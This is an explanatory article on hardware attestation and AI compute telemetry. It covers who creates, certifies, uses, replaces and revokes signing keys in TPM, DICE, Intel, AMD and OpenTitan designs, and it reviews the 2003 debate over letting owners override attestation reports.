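# Key custody and anonymity in hardware attestation and AI compute telemetry

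## What a hardware attestation contains and what its keys do

Hardware attestation lets a chip send signed facts about itself to someone who cannot inspect it. The chip collects facts about its identity, software or state and signs them with a secret key. The recipient checks the signature before relying on them. The technique reached ordinary computers through the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the motherboard. An industry alliance formed in 1999 to develop it, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024). The Trusted Computing Group still writes the specifications. Server processors and AI chips now sign similar reports.

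Most uses of attestation concern software. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) architecture for remote attestation, describes networks that admit only machines with approved software, and manufacturers that release the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after a device has passed a check. Proposals for governing AI go further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) collects twenty hardware mechanisms from that literature, including counters that would report how much work an accelerator (a processor built for AI training and inference) has done. Many devices already send similar figures as telemetry, a regular stream of readings such as use, temperature or location, which the hardware may or may not sign.

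An accelerator in a data centre might report to a regulator on 1 October that it runs firmware version 4.1 and was in use for 612 of September's 720 hours.

### One report from start to finish

The IETF calls the reporting device the attester and its report evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence and passes its finding to a relying party, which decides what to do about it. Here the accelerator is the attester and the regulator is the relying party. The verifier could be a testing firm that the regulator hires or the regulator's own server, since one body can fill several roles. The verifier depends on an endorser, which vouches that the device measures and signs properly, and a reference value provider, which supplies the values that approved firmware should produce. The manufacturer usually fills both of these roles.

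The verifier first sends the accelerator a nonce, a random number that is too long to guess and that the verifier never reuses. The accelerator has to sign this number together with its answers. Otherwise the operator could record one good report and resend it every month.

A chip measures its firmware in stages as the device starts. To measure here means to compute a hash, a short string (256 bits in the common SHA-256 function) that a fixed calculation produces from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The root of trust for measurement, a small piece of code that everyone has to take on trust, hashes the first stage of firmware before running it. That stage hashes the next one, and so on up to the operating system.

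A TPM keeps these hashes in registers that software can extend but cannot overwrite. Weinhold, in *Trusted Computing*, a lecture course at TU Dresden, gives the rule as

R_new = SHA-256(R_old ‖ m)

where m is the new measurement and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Each value folds in all the earlier ones, so malicious code that starts late cannot erase the trace that the previous stage left of it. Order matters as well, because measuring A and then B gives a different result from measuring B and then A. The device therefore also keeps a plain log of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the register from the log and sees whether the two agree.

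When the nonce arrives, the chip bundles it with its measurements and signs the bundle. A digital signature works with a pair of keys. The private key stays in the chip and computes the signature. Anyone who has the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if a single bit of the message has changed. For the example, the verifier receives something like this:

| Part of the report | In the example | What the verifier compares it with |
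|---|---|---|
| Nonce | the random number of 1 October | the number it sent |
| Firmware measurement | the hash of version 4.1 | the manufacturer's published hash for version 4.1 |
| Hours of use | 612 | no reference value exists |
| Signature | covers the three entries above | the chip's public key |
| Certificates | lead from the chip's key to the manufacturer | a root key already on file |

The public key proves little by itself, since anyone can generate a key pair. A certificate is a short file in which another party signs the key along with a statement about it, for instance that the private half is in a genuine chip of a certain model. That party's key has a certificate too, so the verifier follows the certificates from the chip's key to a root key, which has no higher authority above it and whose public half the verifier stored in advance. The verifier decides whether to accept a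 root key, and every certificate below it depends on that decision. The verifier must also check whether any key along the way has been revoked, which means that an issuer has announced that nobody should accept it any longer, for example after a theft.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the list of results that the company's verification software returns for a GPU, contains nearly the same checks. They cover the nonce, the signature, the certificate chain, the revocation status of each certificate and the match between measurements and reference values. The software sends a separate nonce with its revocation query so that nobody can reuse an old "good" response. The reference values come from NVIDIA, and an IETF wiki page shows a public address that serves them by driver and firmware version.

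A matching measurement shows that the accelerator started with version 4.1. The verifier can only check whether the claimed hours fall within a possible range. It would reject a claim of 800 hours in a 720-hour month, but it would accept any false figure below 720.

### Endorsement keys and attestation keys

"The chip's key" in this account is two keys in a TPM. The endorsement key is permanent and shows that the chip is genuine. The manufacturer creates and certifies a different one for each chip during production, and its private half never leaves the chip. The attestation key signs the reports.

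Intel's *Physical TPM Attestation Keys and certificates* describes how a TPM's endorsement key supports its attestation key. Intel's service checks the chip's endorsement certificate against a list of known TPM manufacturers, then issues a certificate for an attestation key and installs it. After that, a verifier checks only the attestation key and its certificate, and the service rejects the certificate if it has expired or Intel has revoked it. One chip can hold several attestation keys, which is useful when different verifiers trust different issuers.

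An endorsement key of this kind can decrypt but cannot sign, so a chip proves that it holds the key by decrypting. Weinhold explains that the issuer encrypts the new attestation certificate so that only the holder of that endorsement key can open it. The certificate confirms that a valid TPM made the attestation key but does not reveal which endorsement key was involved.

According to the Trusted Computing Group, the TPM also will not use the attestation key to sign a forged attestation message that originates outside the chip. If the key could sign any text, the operator's software could write "firmware 4.1, 612 hours", pass it to the chip, and get back a signed report that looked genuine.

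A TPM uses two keys partly out of ordinary cryptographic caution about using one key for two jobs, but mainly for privacy. Each TPM has a single endorsement key, so if that key identified the chip in every report, any two sites that received reports could compare them and recognise the same machine. In *A short introduction to TPMs*, mjg59 calls this "a pretty significant privacy concern". The concern hardly arises for a router or an industrial valve controller, and the Trusted Computing Group recommends shipping such equipment with an open, factory-installed identity.

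Some chips without a TPM build the chain using a scheme called DICE, which the same group specifies for devices with little room for extra circuitry. The manufacturer gives each chip a random secret. At start-up, the chip hashes that secret together with the measurement of the first firmware stage, passes the result to that stage as its own secret, and blocks access to the original until the next restart. Each stage repeats the step and adds a certificate for the next one. The chain therefore reflects both the chip's identity and its software. Its certificates differ between accelerators with identical firmware and change when an accelerator is updated, so the verifier has to read the whole chain from the last certificate back to the manufacturer's root.

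### Why a valid signature does not make a report true

The signature in the example shows that the attestation key signed exactly this message after the verifier sent its nonce. It does not show that the accelerator worked for 612 hours, because the reliability of that figure depends on how it reached the part of the chip that signs.

A TPM does not collect values itself, as Birkholz and colleagues note. Another component supplies them, and the verifier has to trust that component as much as the TPM. They require that the component being examined be unable to give false information to the one examining it. The firmware measurement can meet this requirement fairly well. Code in read-only memory hashes the firmware before the firmware runs, so a modified version has no opportunity to interfere.

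The hours are harder to verify, because something has to count them for a month while the operator's workloads run. If a circuit on the chip does the counting and only the signing block can read it, cheating requires attacking the silicon. If the firmware keeps the count, the figure deserves about as much trust as the firmware. The report also gives the firmware version, so a verifier who has examined version 4.1 and found that it counts correctly can extend that confidence to the 612 hours. But if the operator's driver computes the total and passes it to the signing block as data, the signature adds nothing to the operator's word, even though the cryptography is sound and every check in the table succeeds.

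The Trusted Computing Group concedes the same point about a feature that signs readings from hardware sensors. The signature can show that nobody tampered with a reading after the sensor deposited it, but not that the reading was accurate.

A nonce proves that a signature is recent, but the signed value may be hours old. Birkholz and colleagues give a way to bound its age. Let T be the time on the verifier's clock between sending the nonce and appraising the reply, and let D be the time between when the chip took the reading and when it signed it. The reading is then at most T + D old. For example, a reply that takes two seconds may contain a counter value that the chip saved eleven hours earlier. The chip also supplies D, so the calculation only helps a verifier who already trusts the chip to report it correctly.

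The firmware measurement covers the software only at start-up, so the hash doesn't change if an attacker later takes over the running firmware. A correct hash also doesn't show that the firmware is free of bugs. The whole attestation depends on the private key staying secret. Anyone who extracts the key from the chip, or copies it in the factory before the chip ships, can sign whatever they like.

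### Hardware-signed readings and ordinary telemetry

Ordinary figures for accelerator use are sent without hardware attestation. A monitoring program on the host, the server that contains the accelerator, reads a counter through the driver and sends the value on. An encrypted connection protects the value in transit but proves only which server sent it, and that server belongs to the operator. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. Even NVIDIA's H100, a high-end data-centre model, has no built-in sealed log of its use.

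Host software also takes part in producing a signed report. In a forum post, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer writes that, as they understand it, the host's library and driver pass the request along and a processor on the GPU returns the signed measurements. This is one user's reading, but it fits the general design. A host in this position can delay or withhold the report, but it cannot change the contents without invalidating the signature.

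NVIDIA's list has entries for the driver version, firmware version, hardware model and device identifier, but none for utilisation or hours of use. An accelerator could therefore sign the "4.1" in the example today, while the "612" would come from host software or from the operator's billing records, which already hold chip-hours. The H100 does have relevant counters. Ansari regards adapting them as the cheapest route to metering, but also the weakest against a determined adversary, because they were designed for debugging and can be reached through firmware interfaces. Ansari rates on-chip metering as a whole as "requires R&D".

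Unsigned figures are still useful to an operator watching its own fleet, which has little reason to deceive itself, and in billing, where a customer who pays by the hour will dispute an overcharge. But customers don't complain about hours left off a bill, and a regulator would worry about those hours. A hardware signature is most useful to a reader who distrusts the operator.

The reader of an attestation has to trust whoever controls the keys, which may be only a few parties. When Intel's verification service receives evidence from an NVIDIA GPU, it forwards the evidence to NVIDIA's own service, so the company that built the chip and certified its key also checks its report. A regulator in another country might find that hard to accept, as might an operator who sees no way to contest the result. Evaluating any design therefore requires knowing who can create, certify, use, replace or revoke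 each key.

An attestation scheme's designers must also decide how much a report should reveal about which chip signed it, and to whom. If the report reveals nothing, an operator with one busy accelerator and one idle one could use the idle chip to sign reports for both. If it carries a permanent identifier, everyone who receives reports can track the same chip across months, sites and customers. A middle option is a signature that proves only that the chip belongs to a large group of genuine ones.

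## Who creates, certifies and controls a signing key

Key custody consists of five powers: to create the key, certify it, use it to sign, replace it and revoke it. One company can hold all five, but on most current chips the maker and the operator share them, and firmware performs some automatically. Each power can be abused in a different way, and a careless holder can do similar damage by accident.

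### What each power allows

A party that creates a chip's private key can keep a copy and sign any report it likes. It could also derive the public key from that copy and use it to recognise the chip's reports wherever they are sent. An honest maker with a faulty random number generator might give thousands of chips private keys that an outsider can guess.

A certifier can forge reports without knowing any real chip's private key. It can generate a new key pair, falsely certify that the private key is inside a genuine accelerator, and sign reports from a machine that does not exist. It can also exclude a real chip by refusing it a certificate, and identify chips later if it records which chip received which certificate.

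Whoever runs the device can usually make it sign. If the key signs only messages that the chip itself composes, the operator can't use it to forge reports, unless the design includes an owner override, which makes the chip sign whatever false report the owner chooses. The operator can still refuse to report, and the regulator may be unable to tell a refusal from a broken network card.

Replacing a chip's signing key gives the chip a new identity. This protects someone who buys a used accelerator from the previous owner's keys, but it also lets an operator escape a chip's bad record. An outside party that can replace the key could lock the owner out by installing one that the owner's verifier doesn't recognise. If nobody can replace the key, a single leak makes the chip permanently useless for attestation.

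A party that revokes keys can make every verifier that follows its revocation list reject one chip or an entire product line. The operator would still have working accelerators but could no longer prove anything about them to those verifiers. If the party fails to revoke a stolen key, verifiers continue to accept the thief's forgeries.

### Secrets from the factory

A maker can write a secret into a chip or have the chip generate its own. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, describes both methods. With injection, a secure appliance in the factory generates the secret and writes it into the chip with a certificate. The appliance produces good secrets much faster than the chip could, but the secret briefly exists outside the chip. With self-generation, the secret never leaves the chip, which exports only the matching public key for the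 maker to certify.

The difference matters because many chip companies hire other firms to manufacture and test their products. Open Se Cura, another open-source hardware project, assumes that neither the foundry nor the firm that packages and tests the chips will keep secrets safe, including the keys that sign certificates and those inside the devices. If a chip generates its own secret, a contractor has no copy to steal. But this doesn't protect the certificate-signing key, and a thief with that key could certify any number of chips that don't exist. A buyer also can't easily check which method the maker used, because OpenTitan's certificate format has no field for it.

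DICE, in which each start-up stage derives the next stage's secret, also begins with a factory secret, which the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) calls the Unique Device Secret (UDS). Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* explains that each stage must erase its own secret before it hands over control.

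Firmware hashes are usually public, so anyone with a copy of a chip's UDS could compute the chip's keys for every firmware version, including future ones. According to a presentation by Trusted Firmware (2022), a project that develops start-up software, the UDS is "installed or created early in the life of the device". DICE therefore works with either factory method and has the weaknesses of whichever one the maker chose.

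An attacker who compromises a later layer gains much less. Suppose an attacker exploits a bug in the second stage of firmware 4.1 and copies that stage's secret. When the maker fixes the bug in version 4.2, the stage's hash changes, so the chip derives a new secret that the attacker cannot compute. The verifier must also stop accepting version 4.1, because the stolen secret still produces valid signatures for it. If the update changed only the third stage, the attacker could calculate the new keys from the stolen secret and that stage's public hash.

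Under DICE, anyone who can install different firmware can replace the keys. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* explains that on servers this authority typically starts with the system manufacturer, which ships the machine with default firmware and a set of keys for checking updates. The initial configuration also determines whether anyone else can take over, either by being physically present or through an authenticated remote service, so a buyer may be unable to change the attestation keys on a server they own.

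### Intel's platform keys

Intel's server processors can run software in an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) does this for single programs, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) does something similar for whole virtual machines. Two special enclaves prove to a customer renting a server that a program is running inside such an area.

The Quoting Enclave signs the reports, which Intel calls quotes. According to Kalipso's *DCAP Attestation Verification*, the Quoting Enclave generates its own attestation key and passes the public half to the Provisioning Certification Enclave on the same machine. That enclave signs a short statement about the new key with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel certifies the PCK, so a verifier can follow the signatures from the quote to Intel's root. Intel defines the PCK as unique to a processor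 package or platform. The PCK also depends on the security firmware version, so a firmware update changes it.

Unlike the attestation key, the PCK does not start out private to the machine. According to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, an outside developer's account, each processor derives its PCK from a unique Root Provisioning Key, and Intel keeps a copy of that root key specifically to support attestation. With the copy and knowledge of the derivation, Intel could calculate a machine's PCK and use it to certify an attestation key that no enclave ever held.

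Intel could forge without these copies, because it holds the private key that certifies every PCK. The copies matter more as a target for theft. Someone who stole one Root Provisioning Key could impersonate a particular machine, and verifiers would see a PCK that Intel had properly certified long before. On Xeon Scalable servers, all the processors on a platform share the root keys, which the operator registers through an Intel service during set-up (*Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation*).

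### Running the verifier without holding the root

Intel publishes open-source software, the Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), that an operator can use to build its own verification service. Intel recommends it for networks that cannot reach the internet, companies that want to keep attestation decisions in-house, and distributed applications that shouldn't depend on a single point of verification. Intel also lists preventing "platform anonymity where it is not permitted" as a use. DCAP is now the only form of remote attestation SGX supports, because Intel has discontinued its older service based on Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which concealed which chip in a group was attesting.

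The operator's service still relies on Intel for PCK certificates, lists of revoked certificates, information on which firmware versions are secure, and the identity of the approved Quoting Enclave. Intel supplies these through its online Provisioning Certification Service. Fetching the PCK certificates requires a subscription. A caching server in the data centre can store all of this data, so the verifier doesn't have to contact Intel for each report.

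This arrangement lets the operator examine the evidence without showing it to Intel and decide for itself which machines to accept. The operator can reject a machine that Intel considers sound, or accept an old firmware version for an unimportant job. When Intel's own verification service checks a report, Intel receives the evidence and applies the rules.

But the operator still cannot certify servers. If Intel refuses to issue a certificate for a new server, the operator's verifier has no certificate chain to check. If Intel revokes an existing certificate, the operator can configure its own verifier to ignore the revocation, but a customer or regulator who runs a separate verifier will still reject the machine. If someone steals Intel's certificate-signing key, every DCAP service will accept forged certificates for servers that don't exist until it is updated.

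The operator may have somewhat more freedom over the Quoting Enclave. Intel's *SGX DCAP Caching Service Design Guide* describes it as an enclave that the owner of the attestation infrastructure trusts, while Intel's current guide describes it as "generally signed by Intel". A data centre could in principle use one other than Intel's for its own purposes. The PCK would still certify that enclave's attestation key, but an outside verifier would have to decide whether to trust the enclave.

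A regulator could use a DCAP-style service to check reports without asking the manufacturer about each one, but it would still have to trust that the manufacturer had certified only real chips. That may be acceptable if the regulator mainly distrusts the operator, but the service doesn't help a government that distrusts the manufacturer or the manufacturer's home country.

### AMD's chip key and its cloud key

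AMD's equivalent for virtual machines, SEV-SNP, can sign a report with either of two keys. The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) belongs to one chip. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the chip derives this key from its own secrets and the security versions of its firmware. Although it is called an endorsement key, the VCEK works as an attestation key because it signs reports.

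A chip can compute the VCEK for its current firmware and for older versions, but not for newer ones. The operator's hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can make the chip sign with an older version's key for a while, which gives customers time to obtain the new certificate after an update. An operator can therefore make a machine's firmware look older than it is, but not newer.

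AMD issues the certificates from a public server. The requester supplies the chip's hardware identifier and firmware versions, and the certificate contains that identifier. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), AMD generates each certificate on request and stores none of them. Customers can fetch certificates for firmware that AMD has not released yet, so an upgrade doesn't have to wait for a certificate.

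AMD could not do this if it knew only the public keys that each chip had exported in the factory. For Milan processors, a request contains three version numbers from 0 to 127 and one from 0 to 255. That allows about 537 million combinations per chip, each with a different key. AMD therefore almost certainly holds secret material for every chip and computes the keys as needed. If so, it can also compute the matching private keys and forge a particular chip's reports, as Intel can.

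The alternative is the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which AMD creates for a cloud provider. AMD keeps secret seeds for each provider that enrols, and its *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) specifies one 256-bit seed for each provider and processor generation. To get a key for a server, the provider sends AMD the chip's identifier and firmware version. AMD derives the key material from the seed, encrypts it so that only that chip can decrypt it, and returns it to the provider to load.

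The cloud provider delivers the encrypted package but never sees the key, so it cannot use the key to forge reports. The resulting certificate identifies the provider but not the chip. AMD still learns which chips receive the key, because it needs each chip's identifier to prepare the package.

All of a provider's chips with the same processor generation and firmware version use the same VLEK. An attacker who extracts it from one server can sign for any of them, whereas a stolen VCEK compromises only one chip. AMD can't revoke a stolen VLEK without also affecting the provider's uncompromised machines on that version.

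The operator has considerable control over which key signs a report. By default, a customer's virtual machine can choose between the two keys if the server has both, but the hypervisor can disable the VCEK for that virtual machine. The hypervisor can also disable the VCEK across the whole server, in which case AMD's firmware returns a report with zeroes in place of a signature. Neither setting allows the operator to alter a signed report. The host can also request a report about a customer's virtual machine, but the firmware marks it as a host request and writes zeroes in the space for the customer's data, where a customer would normally put a nonce.

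The choice of key may depend on the type of rental. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* says Amazon's cloud uses the VCEK on dedicated hosts, where one customer has the whole physical server, and the VLEK on servers that several customers share. In both cases the customer verifies a certificate chain that ends at AMD's root. The VLEK certificate names Amazon, but Amazon doesn't decide what counts as a genuine AMD processor.

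### Keys that the owner makes

In 2003, critics of the early TPM standard worried that manufacturers would control computers after selling them. Kursawe and Stüble (2003), in *Improving End-user Security and Trustworthiness of TCG-Platforms*, suggested several changes, including letting the user have the chip generate a new endorsement key to overwrite the manufacturer's. Many feared that someone might compromise the factory process, deliberately or by accident, and create false attestation keys. Having the chip generate a new key after purchase would limit the damage.

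The proposal suits a company that checks its own machines. Suppose a company buys 400 servers. Its staff unpack each one, have its TPM create a new endorsement key, and add the public half to a list. When a server later attests, the company's verifier looks for the key on that list. The verifier doesn't need a manufacturer's certificate to identify the company's servers, because the company's own staff made the list. Kursawe and Stüble likewise say that certificates from the owner or user are enough on a local network.

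The list is much weaker evidence for a regulator. The company could generate a key pair in ordinary software, add it to the list and claim that it belongs to server 401. The regulator could not distinguish that key's signatures from those of a real TPM. It would have to trust the company's claim that any of the keys are in hardware, although attestation was supposed to remove the need for that trust. Kursawe and Stüble saw this as an advantage in one respect, because a film or music company could no longer verify the configuration of a customer's computer and so could not use attestation to enforce digital rights management.

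They offered two ways to return such a chip to a global system. One is to provide a chain of certificates showing that a valid TPM created the new key. The chain would contain a permanent identifier, so the owner could show it once to a trusted party, obtain a fresh certificate for the new key, and delete the chain. The other is to keep the original endorsement key inside the TPM and make it the default again when someone takes ownership of the machine.

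Outsiders can rely on the chain only if the original key was secure. A thief who had copied that key in the factory could build an equally convincing chain for a key that exists only in software. The new key therefore protects the owner's internal checks from a compromised factory, but it doesn't protect outsiders. Keeping the original key wouldn't protect them either, because they would still depend on the factory's security.

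Someone other than the maker could also certify the new key. For example, a regulator could send an inspector to certify each key on the spot after watching the server generate it. The inspector would know which server each key came from, but would still need some reason to believe that the chip keeps the private key inside. That depends on the hardware's design, and most inspectors would have to rely on the maker or a testing laboratory for assurance about the design.

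More than one party can certify the same key. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, has a specification that lets several organisations discover a device's identity keys and issue their own certificates for them. Morphisms' *Cryptographic Keys* describes a similar arrangement in an earlier version of AMD's technology. The chip generated a platform key, the cloud provider's own authority certified it, and a separate proof showed that the processor came from AMD. The provider could mark the machine as its own, and an outsider could still check that it was genuine.

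### Changing owners in OpenTitan

OpenTitan builds this division into the chip. Its documentation calls the manufacturer the Silicon Creator and the party that controls the chip's software the Silicon Owner. The device holds a key for each. The Creator Identity shows that the hardware is genuine, and the Owner Identity shows who controls the chip and which start-up code from the owner it runs.

The chip derives the Owner Identity from a creator's secret, an owner's secret and a value tied to the software. As OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* gives the first step:

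OwnerIntermediateKey = KM_DERIVE(CreatorRootKey, OwnerRootSecret | SoftwareBindingValue)

KM_DERIVE is the chip's key-derivation function, and the vertical bar joins two values. When the owner's secret changes, the chip gets a new Owner Identity even though the creator's secret stays the same. The Creator Identity signs a certificate for the new key, and the owner can have its own certificate authority endorse the key as well. An outsider can then verify the key through the creator's certificate chain, while the owner's internal systems use the owner's chain.

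OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* explains how a chip passes from a seller to a buyer. The seller first erases any secrets and sends the chip a signed command to unlock it. The chip then attests that it is unlocked and no longer attests to any owner. The buyer generates three types of key: one for approving software, one for unlocking the chip in future, and one for endorsing the next owner. The seller signs the public halves. When the chip restarts, it checks this signature and then generates a new random secret for the owner. The chip keeps the seller's keys until the buyer's software has started successfully, in case the buyer's keys are faulty. It then disables the seller's keys and locks itself to the buyer.

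The manufacturer can sign the buyer's keys in place of the seller, but only once the chip is unlocked, and it cannot unlock a chip that belongs to someone else. It therefore cannot use the transfer process to take over a working device, or unlock a chip for an owner who has lost the unlocking key.

The manufacturer still signs the early start-up code that creates the owner's secret and issues the Owner Identity certificate, so the owner has to trust that code. It can also revoke the Creator Identity certificate. An owner with its own certificate authority is expected to keep a registry that matches Creator Identities to Owner Identities so that it can respond to a revocation. The manufacturer can also sell a version of the chip with a fixed owner, so that ownership can't be transferred.

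If an owner updates the manufacturer's part of a chip's start-up code in the field, the update may invalidate the Creator Identity and its certificate. OpenTitan warns that without a shared registry of devices, the chip's next owner would then have to trust a certificate that the current owner provides. A registry avoids this, but anyone who can add entries to it effectively becomes a certifier.

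The table lists who holds each power under these arrangements. "Maker" means the company that sells the chip under its own name. The entries assume that the chip's physical protection holds.

| Arrangement | Creates the secret | Certifies it | Causes it to sign | Replaces it | Revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected factory key | Maker's appliance | Maker | Operator's software | Nobody, unless the design allows it | Maker |
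| Self-generated factory key | Chip | Maker | Operator's software | Nobody, unless the design allows it | Maker |
| DICE | Maker or chip creates the UDS; firmware derives the rest | Maker certifies the first key; each layer certifies the next | Firmware on the device | Whoever can change the firmware | Maker, or a verifier that rejects old firmware |
| Intel SGX and TDX with DCAP | Intel and the processor can both derive the PCK; the Quoting Enclave creates the attestation key | Intel certifies the PCK, which certifies the attestation key | Customer's software, through a host that can block it | A firmware update changes the PCK | Intel |
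| AMD VCEK | AMD (by inference) and the chip can both derive it | AMD | Customer or host; the host can disable it | A firmware update changes it | AMD |
| AMD VLEK | AMD, from a seed for each cloud provider | AMD | Customer or host | AMD, when the provider requests a new one | AMD, for all of the provider's chips on that version |
| OpenTitan Owner Identity | Chip, using the maker's start-up code | Creator Identity, and optionally the owner's authority | Owner's software | Current owner, by transfer or a change of start-up code | Maker for the Creator Identity; owner for its own certificates |
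| Owner-replaced endorsement key (2003 proposal) | Chip, at the owner's command | Owner, or an outside party that accepts the chain | Owner | Owner | Whoever certified it |

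## Owner override: letting the owner choose what the chip reports

The owner of a TPM can switch it off or decline to send a report, but cannot make it sign a false one. Seth Schoen, staff technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003) that owners should have that power, which he called owner override.

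The argument concerned home computers. Microsoft was planning a security layer for Windows that would use a TPM-like chip to prove to remote servers which programs a PC was running. Schoen welcomed much of the hardware, including protected storage for keys and stronger separation between programs. But he objected that the proof could also be used against the computer's owner, because a server could detect that the owner had installed a rival company's browser as easily as it could detect that an intruder had altered the software.

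### How the chip would sign a chosen value

A TPM ordinarily signs the verifier's nonce together with R, its true register values. Schoen, in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, a magazine column from December 2003, proposed that an owner sitting at the machine could have the chip use other values, R′, instead:

Ordinary report: Sign(nonce ‖ R)

Report with override: Sign(nonce ‖ R′)

For the override to work, the chip has to sign both real and owner-chosen reports with the same attestation key, so that the verifier cannot tell them apart. The owner would also need to make up a matching log of measurements, which should be easy using public hashes.

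Malware must not be able to trigger the override. In an earlier sketch quoted in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy*, Schoen pointed out that trusted-computing designs already had to distinguish physical actions at the machine from software commands. Freedom to Tinker, a technology-policy blog, liked the idea but replied that people other than the owner often have physical access to a computer. The 2003 version of the proposal also requires the owner's credentials.

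*EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* (Schoen, 2004) described two ways to get the same effect as the override by changing who holds the keys. The chip could give the owner its private attestation key, or the owner could generate the key elsewhere and load a copy into the chip. Schoen thought these changes might disturb the existing design less. But a virus might steal a key that exists outside the chip, and the owner could use that key to sign reports for a machine that doesn't exist. The override, by contrast, would always need a real chip and someone physically present at it.

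### What a report would then mean

A report of approved values normally means that approved software started, but an override would let the owner send the same report when other software had started. The verifier would therefore have to trust the owner as well as the chip. In Schoen's account, attestation would then reveal only whether the software has changed without the owner's knowledge.

If a virus alters the operating system on a home PC, the registers hold different values at the next start. The virus can't override them because it can't press a button or supply the owner's credentials, so the PC's report shows the change. The owner's email provider, for instance, could then hold back private messages until someone has cleaned the machine.

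This fails if the owner is already using the override for something else. An owner who has the chip report a standard Windows set-up to hide an unusual browser would also hide the virus. Kursawe and Stüble's 2003 proposals, which would also let owners overwrite the endorsement key, avoid the problem by making the substitution conditional. The owner specifies a true value and a value to show in its place, and the chip makes the swap only when it measures that true value. A virus changes the measurement, so the chip reports the real value.

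The override works as intended against a bank that insists on one browser. In 2003, some online banks claimed to require Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and customers got around this by setting another browser to identify itself as Internet Explorer. In *Owner Override IV*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bechtold (2004) noted that Safari, Opera and Konqueror all had this feature and likened it to an owner override. Ordinary attestation would defeat the trick, because the customer could send only an accurate report or none. With the override, the customer could report the values for Internet Explorer and log in.

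A company's own laptops would behave as they do under ordinary attestation, because the company keeps the credentials and its employees are only users. An employee who installs a forbidden program cannot disguise it, so the company's network can refuse the laptop. If the employee owns the laptop, the employee holds the credentials and the company cannot rely on the report.

It isn't always clear who owns a device. Stanford CIS (2005) observed that mobile networks had an interest in treating phones as part of their own infrastructure, with the network as the owner and the customer as only a user. On such a phone, the network would control the override.

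### Why a right to refuse was not enough

Some developers of trusted computing answered that attestation was voluntary, since anyone could decline to send a report. Schoen replied that a website could turn away everyone who declined, and that people who needed the site would comply. Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, written for Intel, added that people who refused could lose services they already had. Once enough customers send attestations, a service can afford to exclude everyone else, and someone with a less common operating system then loses access because of other people's choices.

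He compared computer owners to voters casting a secret ballot, following the economist Thomas Schelling. Nobody can usefully bribe or threaten a voter who can't prove how they voted. Before attestation, a company likewise had no reason to punish customers for failing to prove which software they used, because none of them could. Attestation makes proof possible, so a customer who doesn't provide it looks suspicious.

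The comparison also shows a drawback of the override. Voters cannot waive ballot secrecy, even when they would like to prove how they voted. Similarly, an owner with an override cannot convince a distrustful stranger that the chip's report is true, even when that would be useful.

Schoen argued in 2004 that attestation could reduce competition even if nobody intended it. Someone has to examine a new software configuration before a verifier accepts it, which he thought might cost millions of dollars, and popular systems would be examined first. Without attestation, the developers of a less popular system can make it compatible themselves. The developers of Samba, for example, studied Microsoft's file-sharing protocol and wrote a server that Windows computers accept, without Microsoft's help. If Windows required an attestation, their work would be useless until someone on the Windows side approved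 Samba.

The online game Netrek already had a software version of this problem. Its developers published the source code and wanted others to write compatible programs, but they also wanted to prevent cheating, so their servers admitted only approved copies. Players could modify the code but couldn't use their version in a network game until someone approved it.

### What the override gives up

Schoen conceded that the override would leave cheating in online games possible. A game often sends a player's computer information that the player isn't supposed to see, such as an opponent's position. Attestation could confirm that the computer is running an unmodified game, but a cheat who owns the computer could use the override to report the unmodified version.

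Distributed computing has the same difficulty. Projects such as SETI@home send parts of a large calculation to volunteers' computers. Attestation could give the organisers confidence that the program is intact and the results are genuine, and could help keep the data confidential. Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override and Distributed Computing*, pointed out that these projects need to identify and exclude malicious participants. An override would let them pass as honest.

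Schoen defended the override by arguing that nobody had these assurances in 2003, so it would take away nothing people were using. That is a fair comparison with existing PCs, but it ignores services that attestation might have made possible. In each of these cases, the party reading the report distrusts the owner. A customer who rents a cloud server also distrusts its owner, the operator, as does a regulator who receives reports from an operator's accelerators.

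### The objection that an override makes attestation pointless

Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), a blog post published within days of Schoen's report, compared the override to improving cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them. The post argued that it would be simpler to leave attestation out.

The comparison is exaggerated, because only the owner could forge a report, and only about the owner's machine. A company checking its own laptops would lose nothing. But a reader who distrusts the owner would get no useful evidence from the report, as Schoen intended.

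He later suggested removing attestation as one of several options. The chip would keep sealed storage, which encrypts data so that only the same software on the same machine can decrypt it. An owner would start the computer from a trusted disk and seal a secret to that configuration. The software could later prove that it was unchanged by recovering the secret and using it to answer a challenge. Only the owner would know what the secret stood for, so the method would work only for the owner and people who trusted the owner. Attestation with an override is more practical in that a verifier does not have to set up a secret on each machine beforehand.

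### Whether sealed storage would cause lock-in anyway

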